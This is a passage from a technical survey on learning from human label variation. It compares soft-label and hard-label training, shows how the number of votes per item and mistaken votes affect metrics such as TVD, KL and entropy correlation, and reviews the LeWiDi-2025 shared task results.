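| Mixup | 0.882 | 0.399 | 0.150 | 0.098 | 0.250 |
| Vote shares | 0.869 | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.019 | 0.391 |
| One vote drawn at random in each pass | 0.870 | 0.352 | 0.155 | 0.019 | 0.395 |

Training on the votes cut ECE from 0.070 to 0.019. People agree much more about these images than about ChaosNLI sentences. The difference between the reported cross-entropy and KL divergence implies that the votes have an average entropy of about 0.15 nats, compared with 0.55 and 0.74 for the two parts of ChaosNLI. The network is about 87% accurate, so it is less reliable than the human consensus. A network trained on majority labels is probably overconfident here, and softer targets bring its confidence down toward its accuracy. On ChaosNLI, the same kind of training pushed confidence below accuracy. Training on votes can therefore lower or raise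 ECE, depending on how much people disagree and how accurate the model is.

Mixup had the highest accuracy and the lowest Brier score, though its lead on the Brier score was within the variation between runs. It had a worse KL divergence than the network trained on vote shares, and the worst ECE. Its entropy correlation was even lower than that of the network trained on majority labels. As in the DeBERTa experiment, label smoothing reduced the distance to the votes but had the lowest entropy correlation in the table.

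Drawing one vote at random for each image, and a new one in every pass through the data, worked as well as training on the full vote shares. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh show that this is because the two methods have the same average gradient. For a single label y, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the raw scores is the prediction q minus a vector with 1 for y and 0 elsewhere. Averaged over the votes, that vector becomes the vote shares p, so the average gradient is q − p, the same as for soft labels. The target in each training step can therefore be a single label, as long as the network sees the votes in their true proportions over time. Keeping the same drawn vote for 50 passes, instead of drawing a new one each time, raised cross-entropy against the votes from 0.503 to 0.669.

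### When accuracy rises too

The small gain in accuracy for DeBERTa was not typical of all models. Kohli repeated the comparison with RoBERTa-large, which starts from training on MNLI alone, and with a DeBERTa that had no earlier training on NLI. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* instead fixed a general-purpose text or image model and trained only a small two-layer classifier on its output. One of its datasets, CIFAR-10H-Hard, has 1,103 CIFAR-10H images, chosen to cover all levels of disagreement. The table sets these results beside the others:

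| Experiment | Accuracy, hard labels (%) | Accuracy, soft labels (%) | KL, hard labels | KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, DeBERTa | 76.9 | 77.8 | 0.226 | 0.136 |
| Kohli, RoBERTa-large | 74.7 | 78.4 | 0.356 | 0.145 |
| Kohli, DeBERTa without earlier NLI training | 68.4 | 73.9 | 0.387 | 0.208 |
| *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, ChaosNLI | 51.8 | 55.3 | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, CIFAR-10H-Hard | 78.5 | 78.1 | 0.596 | 0.406 |
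| Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, CIFAR-10H | 85.7 | 86.9 | 0.575 | 0.356 |

KL divergence fell every time, but larger falls did not reliably come with larger gains in accuracy. For DeBERTa, a 40% reduction in KL came with a gain of 0.9 points, while in the ChaosNLI experiment of *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, a 13% reduction came with a gain of 3.6 points. On CIFAR-10H-Hard, KL fell by about a third and accuracy did not change significantly. The pattern was the same on the POPQUORN politeness ratings, where KL fell by about 16%.

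The gains on ChaosNLI were largest for models that started out weak. Of Kohli's three models, the best gained 0.9 points, the middle one 3.7 and the worst 5.5. The classifier in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* was weaker still. With hard labels it scored 51.8%, while always giving the most common label would score at most about 50% on the whole dataset. A strong model already gives the majority label wherever the votes clearly favour it, so most of its remaining errors are on near-ties, where a better estimate of the votes changes few answers.

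The weaker models may also have gained because soft labels reduce overfitting to close votes. Suppose an item has votes of 51/47/2 and a model predicts exactly those shares. Training on the soft label gives a gradient of zero, so the model doesn't change. A hard label still pushes the leading label's score up and the runner-up's down strongly. With only about 2,000 training items, a model that fits many such hard labels learns distinctions that a few annotators could have reversed. Consistent with this, validation loss showed that the hard-label classifiers in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* began to overfit earlier in training.

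Even on ChaosNLI, the accuracy gain is unreliable. Kohli tested three train-test splits, and DeBERTa with soft labels beat the best smoothed model on KL divergence, Brier score and entropy correlation in all nine comparisons, but on accuracy in only two.

An accuracy gain from training on votes may also come from better majority labels rather than from the spread of votes. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) raise this objection in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* to the experiments in which Peterson and colleagues compared training on votes with training on official labels. If the majority vote differs from the official label on some images, training on votes also corrects those labels.

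To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues collected about six new judgements on each of some 5,500 images of digits. Annotators answered yes, no or unsure for every digit from 0 to 9, and an "unsure" counted half as much as a yes. Some images came from the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. The rest came from Ambiguous-MNIST, whose makers blended pairs of digits with a neural network and labelled the results with a digit classifier. The annotators' majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the blended ones.

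The researchers trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the votes. The table lists results in that order for LeNet, the most capable of the networks, with accuracy measured against the new majority labels.

| Test images | Accuracy (%) | KL |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all annotators agreed | 93.9, 93.5, 95.2 | 0.178, 0.175, 0.181 |
| MNIST, annotators differed | 73.9, 73.7, 76.6 | 2.214, 1.661, 0.669 |
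| Blended digits, all annotators agreed | 77.7, 92.5, 96.5 | 0.529, 0.266, 0.262 |
| Blended digits, annotators differed | 56.3, 60.7, 65.1 | 1.612, 0.905, 0.479 |

On MNIST, new majority labels did not improve accuracy, but training on the votes added 1.6 to 2.9 points. On the blended digits where annotators agreed, the new majority labels alone added 14.8 points and the votes added another 4.0. Correcting labels can therefore produce most of an accuracy gain where the original labels are poor, but the votes raised accuracy in every group. Pavlovic and colleagues describe the MNIST gains as modest compared with the variation between runs, although the gains on disputed images were statistically significant for the two more capable networks.

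When all annotators agree on an image, its soft label is the same as its hard label. Any accuracy that training on votes adds on unanimous test images must therefore come from what the network learned on disputed training images. Accuracy on the unanimous test images rose, while KL divergence hardly changed. On disputed test images, training on votes cut KL divergence by about half or more but raised accuracy by only three to four points.

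The accuracy figures also depend heavily on whose labels count as correct. On disputed blended digits, the LeNet trained on the classifier's labels matched those labels 88.0% of the time, and the one trained on votes matched them 59.4% of the time. Against the annotators' majority, the LeNet trained on votes did better, scoring 65.1% to the other's 56.3%.

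## How many votes per item the comparison needs, and what mistaken votes do

The vote shares used to train and test these models are estimates. One hundred people labelled each ChaosNLI item, and another hundred would have produced slightly different shares. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which concerns people's preferences between two answers, gives the standard result for votes drawn at random from a population. The share observed in m votes is right on average, and its variance falls as 1/m. If 62% of all annotators would choose entailment, the observed share has a standard error of 0.22 with five votes, 0.11 with 20 and 0.05 with 100. This error affects each measure differently, and with very few votes some measures rank the worse model higher.

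### Scoring against a single vote

Suppose the shares 62/25/13 from the earlier worked example are exactly right for the population, but a test set has only one vote per item. If that vote is for label y, the TVD of a prediction q is 1 − q_y. Label k comes up with probability pₖ, so the expected TVD is:

E[TVD] = 1 − Σₖ pₖqₖ

A forecast of the true shares scores 1 − (0.62² + 0.25² + 0.13²) = 0.536. A forecast that puts everything on entailment scores 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, which is better because lower scores are better. The formula is linear in q, so moving probability to the most popular label always lowers the score, and the best forecast puts all its probability there. TVD then behaves like an error rate, since a fully certain forecast scores exactly the per-annotator error rate of its answer.

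The Brier score ranks the two forecasts correctly. Its average against single votes is the squared distance from the true shares plus a constant that is the same for every forecast, here 0.536. The true shares therefore score 0.536, and the fully certain forecast, whose squared distance is 0.224, scores 0.76. Cross-entropy, which is linear in the votes, also ranks them correctly. The table compares five forecasts for this item, including Models A, B and C from the worked example.

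| Forecast | TVD from the true shares | Expected TVD, five votes | Expected TVD, one vote | Expected Brier score, one vote | Expected cross-entropy, one vote (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 0 | 0.229 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.908 |
| Model B (0.70, 0.18, 0.12) | 0.080 | 0.238 | 0.505 | 0.548 | 0.925 |
| Model C (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | 0.220 | 0.310 | 0.620 | 0.625 | 1.014 |
| Model A (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.360 | 0.369 | 0.389 | 0.738 | 1.762 |
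| Certain of entailment | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.760 | Infinite |

With one vote per item, TVD ranks the true shares fourth out of five, behind the two most overconfident forecasts. With five votes, the order is correct again, but the gap between Models A and B is 0.13 instead of 0.28.

Jensen–Shannon divergence also favours overconfidence, though less strongly. Take an item with two labels on which 70% of people choose the first, and a model that gives that label probability x. If the single vote is for the first label, the divergence in bits is:

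f(x) = 1 + ½ [x log₂ x − (1 + x) log₂(1 + x)]

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is f(x) if the vote is for the first label and f(1 − x) if it is for the second, so its expected value is 0.7 f(x) + 0.3 f(1 − x). This is 0.266 for the true forecast of 0.70, falls to a minimum of 0.258 near 0.82, and rises to 0.300 at certainty. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, does worse because it favours a fully certain forecast, as TVD does. Its expected value falls from 0.499 at 0.70 to 0.457 at 0.82 and 0.300 at certainty.

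Baan and colleagues' claim that their TVD score is a proper scoring rule therefore holds only against the whole human label distribution. How close a test set comes to that distribution depends on its number of votes per item. With two labels, TVD is the absolute difference between the predicted and observed share of one label. Its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the median of the observed share, while the expected Brier score is lowest at the mean. The mean always equals the true share, but the median of a few votes may not. On the 70/30 item, the median observed share is 1 with one vote, 0.67 with three, 0.80 with five and 0.70 with either ten or 100. The bias can therefore go in either direction, and on this item it is gone at ten votes. With the 100 votes per item that Baan and colleagues used, it is negligible.

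### Few votes make every model look worse

Sampling error also raises the TVD of a perfect forecast. On the 62/25/13 item, a forecast of the true shares has an expected TVD of 0.54 against one vote, 0.23 against five, 0.11 against 20 and 0.05 against 100. The TVDs that Riedler and colleagues measured against five votes therefore can't be compared with TVDs measured against 100.

For KL divergence with K labels, a perfect forecast scores roughly (K − 1)/(2m) nats against m votes. With three labels, that is about 0.01 for 100 votes and 0.05 for 20, a rise of about 0.04. In Kohli's test with 20 held-out annotators, KL was higher than in the test against all 100 votes by a similar amount: 0.035 for soft-label training and 0.037 for the best smoothed model. Most of the rise probably comes from the smaller sample, which increases both models' KL about equally and leaves the gap between them almost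 unchanged.

Entropy correlation is more fragile, because a small sample usually understates disagreement. Three votes on three labels can only have an entropy of 0, 0.918 or 1.585 bits. The true entropy of the 62/25/13 item is 1.31 bits, but three random annotators agree completely about a quarter of the time, which gives a measured entropy of zero. With one vote per item, every entropy is zero and the correlation cannot be computed. On ChaosNLI, the entropy of three sampled votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for 20. In the test with held-out annotators, entropy correlation fell by about 0.07 for both models.

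### How many votes training needs

Kohli also measured how many votes per item a model needs for training. He trained DeBERTa on vote shares computed from random samples of 3 to 100 votes per item, with five training runs and five random samples for each sample size. Each result is a percentage of the gain from replacing majority labels with the shares of all 100 votes. He repeated the experiment on DICES-990, a set of 990 conversations, each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people.

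| Votes per training item | KL, ChaosNLI | Entropy correlation, ChaosNLI | Share of KL gain, ChaosNLI | Share of entropy gain, ChaosNLI | Share of KL gain, DICES | Share of entropy gain, DICES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0.482 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.569 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.588 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.608 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
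| 20 | 0.140 | 0.633 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 0.648 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |
| All (100 or 58) | 0.135 | 0.652 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Three votes per item, kept as shares, brought DeBERTa much closer to the human label distribution than the majority label of 100 people did. Entropy correlation improved more slowly. On ChaosNLI, the difference between the percentage of the KL gain achieved and the percentage of the gain in entropy correlation was statistically significant up to 20 votes and had disappeared by 50. RoBERTa-large showed the same pattern, with 86% of the KL gain but 54% of the gain in entropy correlation at three votes, and 96% and 78% at 20.

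Kohli's explanation is that KL depends mostly on the probability of the majority label, which a few votes estimate well, while entropy also depends on the shares of the less popular labels. Another reason may be that much of the KL gain comes from softer predictions alone. In the main DeBERTa experiment, label smoothing, which uses no information beyond the majority label, produced more than half of the KL gain and almost none of the gain in entropy correlation. Training on three noisy votes per item also softens predictions on average, but a model needs more precise targets to learn which items divide people.

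Adding a small constant to each label's count can partly make up for having fewer votes when the metric is KL. With a third of a vote added to each label, ten votes of 7/3/0 become shares of 0.67, 0.30 and 0.03 instead of 0.70, 0.30 and 0. Training on ten votes with this correction reached a KL of 0.137, almost the same as the 0.136 for 100 votes in the same set of runs. Entropy correlation was still lower, at 0.617 against 0.640. With three votes, adding a full vote to each label worsened KL from 0.160 to 0.209.

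The content-safety result, from DICES, is weaker evidence than the table suggests. DICES has two labels instead of ChaosNLI's three, far fewer items, and a majority label of "unsafe" on 83.5% of them, so the faster gain in KL may come from the simpler label set. The DICES figure for all 58 votes also comes from a single run.

Both experiments reduced only the votes used for training. Scoring and early stopping always used the full set of votes, so the thresholds of ten votes for KL and 20 to 50 for entropy correlation do not apply to test sets. The experiments also do not show whether a fixed budget is better spent on more votes per item or on more items.

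### Twenty votes as a reference point

To show how good a realistic forecast could be, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each pair in the SNLI part of ChaosNLI and used the vote shares as a prediction. They did this twice and computed the TVD of each prediction from all 100 votes. The KL divergence between the two distributions of errors across items was 0.004. It was 0.688 from the first distribution to RoBERTa's and 0.611 from the first to that of the temperature-scaled RoBERTa. With TVD in place of KL divergence, the three values were 0.022, 0.500 and 0.454.

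The figure of 0.004 shows only that two samples of 20 votes make errors of about the same size, not that 20 votes are enough for an accurate estimate. The 20 votes are also among the 100 they are compared with, which makes their errors roughly 10% smaller than they would be against the true shares. That reduction is far too small to explain the gap to RoBERTa. On the 62/25/13 item, the TVD between a sample of 20 votes and the full 100 would be about 0.10, less than half of RoBERTa's average over the dataset even after temperature scaling.

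Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, express a model's distance from the human label distribution as a number of human votes. The shares of m random votes have an expected squared distance of J/m from that distribution, where J is the average over items of 1 − Σₖ pₖ². Dividing J by a model's average squared distance gives the number of votes that would be equally close. They found that the combined answers of 32 language models on ChaosNLI matched 2.3 votes on the MNLI part, 3.8 on the SNLI part and 3.4 on αNLI. Because the models tend to be wrong in the same way, adding more like them would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

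DeBERTa with soft labels can be measured in the same unit. Its average squared distance (its Brier score) was 0.079, and the uncertainty term in Kohli's split of the Brier score limits J to 1 − 0.247 − 0.333 = 0.42 on those test items, so the model is worth at most about five votes. The sampling error in a test set with five votes per item could thus be as large as the model's own error. This does not bias a comparison by Brier score, since the sampling error adds the same amount to every model's score, but it makes small differences harder to detect.

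*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which estimates how polarised people's ratings of an item are, also points to about 20 votes per item. It finds that the standard error shrinks only marginally beyond 20 annotators, although some variability remains however many there are. It concludes that 20 per item are sufficient for its purpose, but the threshold may not transfer to the distances used here because polarisation is only one feature of the votes.

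A larger sample does not remove differences between groups of annotators. In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared votes on 15 items that appear in four NLI datasets, each with different annotators. Only 2.2% of the pairwise comparisons gave identical vote shares, while 43.3% gave the same ranking of the labels. They recommend scoring models on rankings as well as shares because rankings are more stable. The evidence for that stability is thin. Two of the datasets have only four or five annotators per item, so their shares would seldom match those of 100 people even if all the annotators came from the same population. The rankings also differed in more than half of the comparisons.

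### Votes that are mistakes

More votes reduce sampling error but not the rate of mistakes. If some votes are careless, a model can come closer to the human label distribution by predicting the careless votes too. Suppose everyone understands an item the same way, but 5% of annotators click at random among three labels. The expected shares are about 0.967, 0.017 and 0.017. A model that predicts (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) has a KL divergence of 0.063 nats, while one that reproduces the careless clicks has a divergence of zero.

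If a fraction ε of the votes on an item are mistakes, the observed vote shares differ from the shares among the valid votes by a TVD of at most ε. Removing the mistakes can therefore change any model's TVD by at most ε and the gap between two models by at most 2ε. KL has no such limit. One mistaken vote in 100 for a label with a predicted probability of 0.0001 adds 0.046 nats, about a third of the average KL of DeBERTa with soft labels.

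In the VariErr study, Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators explain their labels and later judge all the explanations. The annotators did not uphold 11% of their own explained labels. At that rate, only a TVD gap above 0.23 would be certain to remain once the mistakes were removed, and most gaps between models are much smaller. This bound is a worst case, which assumes that nearly all the mistakes favour the same model.

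They counted a label as an error on an item if every annotator who gave it rejected their own explanation. Of 878 labels (counting each label once per item), 129 were errors, or about 15%. This rate is probably higher than in ordinary data, because all the items came from the disputed MNLI part of ChaosNLI. Much of the disagreement remained after the errors were removed. The average number of labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50.

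Whether a label counts as an error also depends on who judges it. In one item, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction and later rejected that label, but two of the other three accepted it. The label is an error under the self-judgement rule, but not if the majority of the other annotators decides. The majority rule is stricter overall and leaves only 642 labels, or 1.28 per item.

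Unpopular labels are often valid. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators had chosen them, and only 35 of the 100 least popular were errors. Deleting those 100 labels would therefore remove almost two valid labels for every mistake. The 100 labels that GPT-4 rated most suspect, after also reading the explanations, included 46 errors. The 100 most suspect according to the other three annotators' judgements included 47.

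Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tested in *EVADE* whether removing mistakes brings a model closer to the votes. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on the VariErr labels, giving equal probability to every label an item had received, and tested them on 550 other ChaosNLI items. Removing the errors that annotators had admitted raised KL divergence from 0.170 to 0.251 for BERT and from 0.167 to 0.247 for RoBERTa. F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for the predicted labels, fell from 0.584 to 0.550 for BERT and from 0.625 to 0.613 for RoBERTa.

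One possible explanation is that the ChaosNLI votes contain similar mistakes, so a model trained on cleaned labels loses credit for not copying them. A simpler one is that deleting labels makes the targets sharper. Four annotators give few labels to begin with, and an item left with one label becomes a hard target. The results for labels generated by language models support this. Before any checking, three of the models produced explanations for all three labels on practically every item, which amounts to a uniform target. BERT trained on these had a KL of 0.118, better than with the human labels, but an F1 of only 0.450. (These KL values appear to be averages over the three labels, about a third of the usual figure, so they are not comparable with KL elsewhere.)

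Zuo and colleagues used four language models, each with three kinds of prompt, to remove suspected errors from human labels, then trained both BERT and RoBERTa on each result. Compared with training on the uncleaned labels, F1 improved in all 24 cases, but KL got worse in 23. The cleaning probably helped the classifiers choose the right label while making their probabilities too sharp.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* proposes a statistical way to separate mistakes from variation. Each annotator may have a stable personal view of the correct label, which can differ from the shared one. A vote reflects this view, but it can be distorted by the difficulty of the item, the annotator's general habits and momentary lapses caused by, for example, tiredness. The method treats differences between stable views as variation and the distortions as mistakes.

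The paper applied two definitions of error to the VariErr data. When an error meant a label that differed from the consensus, the odds of error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items. When it meant a label that the annotator later rejected, the odds were 0.68 times as high. Annotators thus often stood by labels that differed from the consensus on ambiguous items. The first result is partly due to the method, because the paper identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves.

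The paper's diagnostic test models the chance that one annotator, the judge, accepts a label given by another, the labeller. If most of the variation comes from the items, the task probably has one shared truth and some items are simply hard. If it comes mainly from the labellers and from pairs who consistently agree or disagree, several valid views are more likely. On VariErr, the variance was 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labellers. The paper interprets this as favouring individual truths, but by its own criterion the evidence is mixed, because the variances for labellers and pairs are far below that for items. The judge variance is the largest, but it shows mainly that some judges are stricter than others, and there were only four judges.

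The paper recommends having the same people label the same items repeatedly, and recording who they are, to separate mistakes from stable views. A single vote per person on each item, as in ChaosNLI, cannot show whether that person would choose the same label again.

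## The 2025 Learning with Disagreements task: predicting each annotator or the whole spread

A model can match the vote shares on an item while being wrong about every person who voted, because the shares do not show who cast which vote. Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of competitions for systems that learn from human label variation, tested these two kinds of prediction separately in its third edition. Teams predicted the distribution of human labels for each item in one subtask and the label that each annotator gave in the other.

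The first Learning with Disagreements task, in 2021, combined six language and image datasets. More than 100 teams downloaded them, but few entered. For the second, the organisers chose only subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, for which *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) calls training on aggregated labels obviously inappropriate. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results of the third, which ran alongside the 2025 NLPerspectives workshop on preserving annotators' differing views.

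### Four datasets

| Dataset | Question for the annotators | Answers | Items | Annotators in total | Annotators per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic is this reply? | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 4 to 6 |
| MultiPICo, nine languages | Is this social media reply ironic? | Yes or no | 18,778 | 506 | 2 to 21, about 5 on average |
| Paraphrase Detection | How closely do two questions paraphrase each other? | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 4 |
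| VariErr NLI | Does the premise support the hypothesis? | One or more of the three NLI labels | 500 | 4 | Up to 4 |

In the VariErr dataset, annotators later judged their own explanations, but the competition used only their first labels. The test sets have 704 items for sarcasm, 3,756 for irony and only 50 each for paraphrase and NLI, so scores on the last two are imprecise.

All four datasets identify each annotator and give their age and gender, though some of these details are missing for sarcasm. A typical annotator contributed about 120 training labels to the irony data and about 29 to the sarcasm data. The two small datasets had four annotators each, who contributed about 400 training labels apiece in one and 360 in the other. Every annotator in the test data also appears in the training data, so the results do not show how well a system would predict the labels of someone new.

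### Measures for the two subtasks

For the irony and NLI data, the organisers compared distributions with the Manhattan distance, which is TVD without the factor of one half:

Manhattan(p, q) = Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ| = 2 · TVD(p, q)

For the two rating scales they used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of "work" that turns one distribution into the other, where work is the share of votes moved times the number of scale points it moves. If Pₙ and Qₙ are the human and predicted shares at or below point n, it equals:

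W(p, q) = Σₙ |Pₙ − Qₙ|

One item in the sarcasm data has a friend saying "hi!" and a reply of "hi". Four people rated the sarcasm 1, 1, 2 and 3. A model that puts all its probability on a rating of 4 has a Wasserstein distance of 2.25, and one that puts it all on 6 has a distance of 4.25. Both have a TVD of 1, because TVD ignores how far apart two ratings are.

The second subtask used the per-annotator error rate for irony and NLI. In earlier sections, this rate was computed for a model that gives one answer for everyone, but here the predicted label can differ between annotators. For the rating scales, the organisers averaged the absolute difference between each person's true and predicted ratings and divided it by the range of the scale, which is 5 for sarcasm and 10 for paraphrase. VariErr annotators could choose several labels, so both NLI measures treat each of the three labels as a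 separate yes-or-no question and average the results.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose ten people judge whether a reply is ironic, and five say yes and five say no. Model X predicts the wrong label for three of the yes voters and three of the no voters. Its per-annotator error is 60%, but its TVD is 0 because it still predicts five yes votes and five no votes. Model Y is wrong about only two of the yes voters, so its error is 20%. But it predicts three yes votes and seven no votes, which gives a TVD of 0.2, or 0.4 on the competition's Manhattan scale. Model X therefore has the lower distance despite its higher error.

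In general, suppose a model wrongly predicts no for u of the m annotators and wrongly predicts yes for v of them. Then:

per-annotator error = (u + v) / m

TVD = |u − v| / m

The distance can therefore never exceed the error. This also holds for more than two labels, because each wrong prediction moves one of the m votes to another label, which changes the TVD by at most 1/m. The distance equals the error when all the errors go in the same direction, as they do on a yes-or-no item if the model predicts the same label for everyone.

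On the item with five votes each way, a model that predicts the opposite of every person's vote has a distance of zero and an error of 100%. The highest error possible at zero distance falls as people agree more. On the 62/25/13 item, a model with a distance of zero must assign entailment to 62 people. Only 38 people chose something else, so at least 24 of those predictions are right, and the error is at most 76%. On a unanimous item, a distance of zero means an error of zero.

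The same reasoning applies to rating scales. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that votes must move to turn the human distribution into the predicted one. Moving each person's vote from the true rating to the predicted one is one way to do this, so the Wasserstein distance cannot exceed the average absolute difference between the true and predicted ratings, in scale points.

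These limits apply only if a team's distribution is a count of its individual predictions. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, built theirs this way. They showed GPT-4o ten earlier labels by an annotator, asked for that person's label on a new item, and then counted the answers. The table converts their scores to matching units:

| Dataset | Distance of the counted distribution | Average individual error |
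|---|---|---|
| Irony (TVD, error rate) | 0.235 | 0.300 |
| NLI (TVD, error rate) | 0.191 | 0.228 |
| Sarcasm (scale points) | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Paraphrase (scale points) | 1.12 | 1.34 |

Only 8% to 22% of the individual error cancelled out, so these predictions are much closer to Model Y than to Model X. Ignatev and colleagues noticed that the models they tried often predicted that annotators would all agree on items that look straightforward. In one exchange, a user recalls India's old coins and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators called the reply ironic.

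### Results

The leaderboard lists 13 teams for the distribution subtask and nine for the individual one. The table shows the six teams that entered every dataset in both subtasks. Each cell gives the distribution score first and the individual score second. Lower scores are better.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746, 0.156 | 0.422, 0.289 | 1.200, 0.119 | 0.449, 0.270 |
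| DeMeVa | 0.792, 0.172 | 0.469, 0.300 | 1.120, 0.134 | 0.382, 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.835, 0.228 | 0.447, 0.319 | 0.983, 0.080 | 0.233, 0.124 |
| McMaster | 0.803, 0.213 | 0.439, 0.311 | 1.605, 0.199 | 0.638, 0.343 |
| BoN Appetit | 0.928, 0.231 | 0.466, 0.414 | 1.797, 0.228 | 0.356, 0.272 |
| NLP-ResTeam | 1.393, 0.291 | 0.551, 0.326 | 3.136, 0.418 | 1.000, 0.345 |
| Most frequent answer | 1.170, 0.239 | 0.518, 0.316 | 3.231, 0.362 | 0.595, 0.345 |
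| Random answer | 1.543, 0.352 | 0.687, 0.499 | 3.350, 0.367 | 0.676, 0.497 |

The organisers ranked the teams on each dataset, treating systems as tied if their scores did not differ significantly, and averaged the ranks. Opt-ICL, DeMeVa, twinhter and McMaster took the top four places, in that order, in both subtasks. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, the first three derived their distributions from predictions about individual annotators, which suggests that modelling individuals helps predict the distribution too.

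In 2023, Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues had also predicted individual annotators as a step towards predicting disagreement, in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, but their system did poorly on datasets where annotators held distinct opinions. They argued that the metrics should change, because decision makers may want to amplify minority views even if that makes predictions of the distribution less accurate. The 2025 systems show that this loss of accuracy is avoidable, at least when a system has seen many earlier labels from the same people.

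### Where the rankings part

The two subtasks give the most different results on the irony data. The "most frequent" baseline ignores the item. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues describe it as predicting the average training distribution in one subtask and each annotator's most common label in the other. It finished eighth on distance but tied for second on individual error, where only Opt-ICL beat it by a significant margin. The best system reduced the baseline's distance by 19% but its error by only 9%. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of annotators made individuals hard to predict.

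The clearest reversal involves BoN Appetit, the system Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*. On irony, it had a better distance than the baseline (0.466 against 0.518) but a worse individual error (41.4% against 31.6%). DeMeVa had almost the same distance, 0.469, with an error of 30.0%. The two systems tied for sixth on distance, but on error DeMeVa tied for second and BoN Appetit was ninth.

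BoN Appetit used Qwen3-32B, a language model that reasons before answering, without training it on the competition's data. Separate prompts asked for the distribution and for a list of the annotators' labels, and the team combined ten answers to each prompt. On the training items, the combined distributions beat the baseline, with a distance of 0.24 against 0.26. These distances appear to be on half the leaderboard's scale. The combined lists did worse than the baseline, with an error of 40% against 30%.

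One likely reason is that a model can predict roughly how many people will dissent without being able to predict which ones. Suppose three of five people say no and two say yes. Predicting no for everyone gives an error of 40% and a TVD of 0.4. Assigning three no labels and two yes labels to the five people at random reproduces the distribution, but its expected error is 48%. To lower that error while still matching the distribution, a model has to identify which people are more likely to say yes.

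Ruiz and colleagues also had a second model grade the reasoning steps in each of the ten answers and kept the highest-graded answer. This did about as well as taking a single answer. Always picking the best of the ten would have cut the irony error to 18%, so the model often produced good answers that were not graded highest.

Other reversals are weaker. On sarcasm, the baseline that always predicts the most frequent answer had a much larger distance than twinhter and BoN Appetit (1.170 against 0.835 and 0.928), but the three tied on individual predictions. On NLI, BoN Appetit had a smaller distance than DeMeVa but a higher error, though neither difference was significant on 50 items. NLP-ResTeam matched the baseline's error on NLI, but its distance of 1.000 was worse than random guessing. A submission of all zeros would score exactly 1.000, so the submitted file may have been faulty.

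On paraphrase and NLI, twinhter was clearly the best at predicting individual annotators. It trained a BERT classifier on pairs of a text and an annotator, and like Opt-ICL and DeMeVa, it used the annotators' written explanations. Its error on NLI was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the baseline. With only four annotators and hundreds of labels from each, a system can learn a lot about each person. On paraphrase, twinhter's individual predictions were off by an average of 0.80 scale points, while the Wasserstein distance of its predicted distribution was 0.98. Because the distance is larger than the average error, the limit derived above implies that the distribution cannot be a simple count of the individual predictions.

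### One set of probabilities, two submissions

Opt-ICL shows why a team might submit different answers to the two subtasks. In *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on more than 40 datasets of varied human answers and then on the competition's own data. Each prompt included as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit. The model returned a probability for each label the annotator might give.

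For the individual subtask, Sorensen and Choi submitted the most probable label on irony and NLI and the median of the predicted ratings on the two scales. The median minimises the expected absolute difference if the probabilities are accurate. For the distribution subtask on irony and paraphrase, they averaged the predicted probabilities across annotators.

Suppose the model gives each of five annotators a 40% chance of saying "ironic", and two of them do. The best single label for each person is "not ironic", which is wrong 40% of the time. If we count those labels, the predicted vote is unanimous and the TVD is 0.4. If we average the probabilities instead, we get the exact 40/60 split and a TVD of 0. No single set of labels based on these probabilities is best for both subtasks.

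On the sarcasm and NLI development data, Sorensen and Choi got better scores by mixing the averaged probabilities half and half with a count of the single labels, which sharpens the distribution, than by using the average alone. This may be because each item has only about four votes. As shown earlier for TVD, a distance measured against only a few votes can favour a forecast that is more certain than the true shares. The Wasserstein distance has the same weakness, because it adds up absolute differences between cumulative shares.

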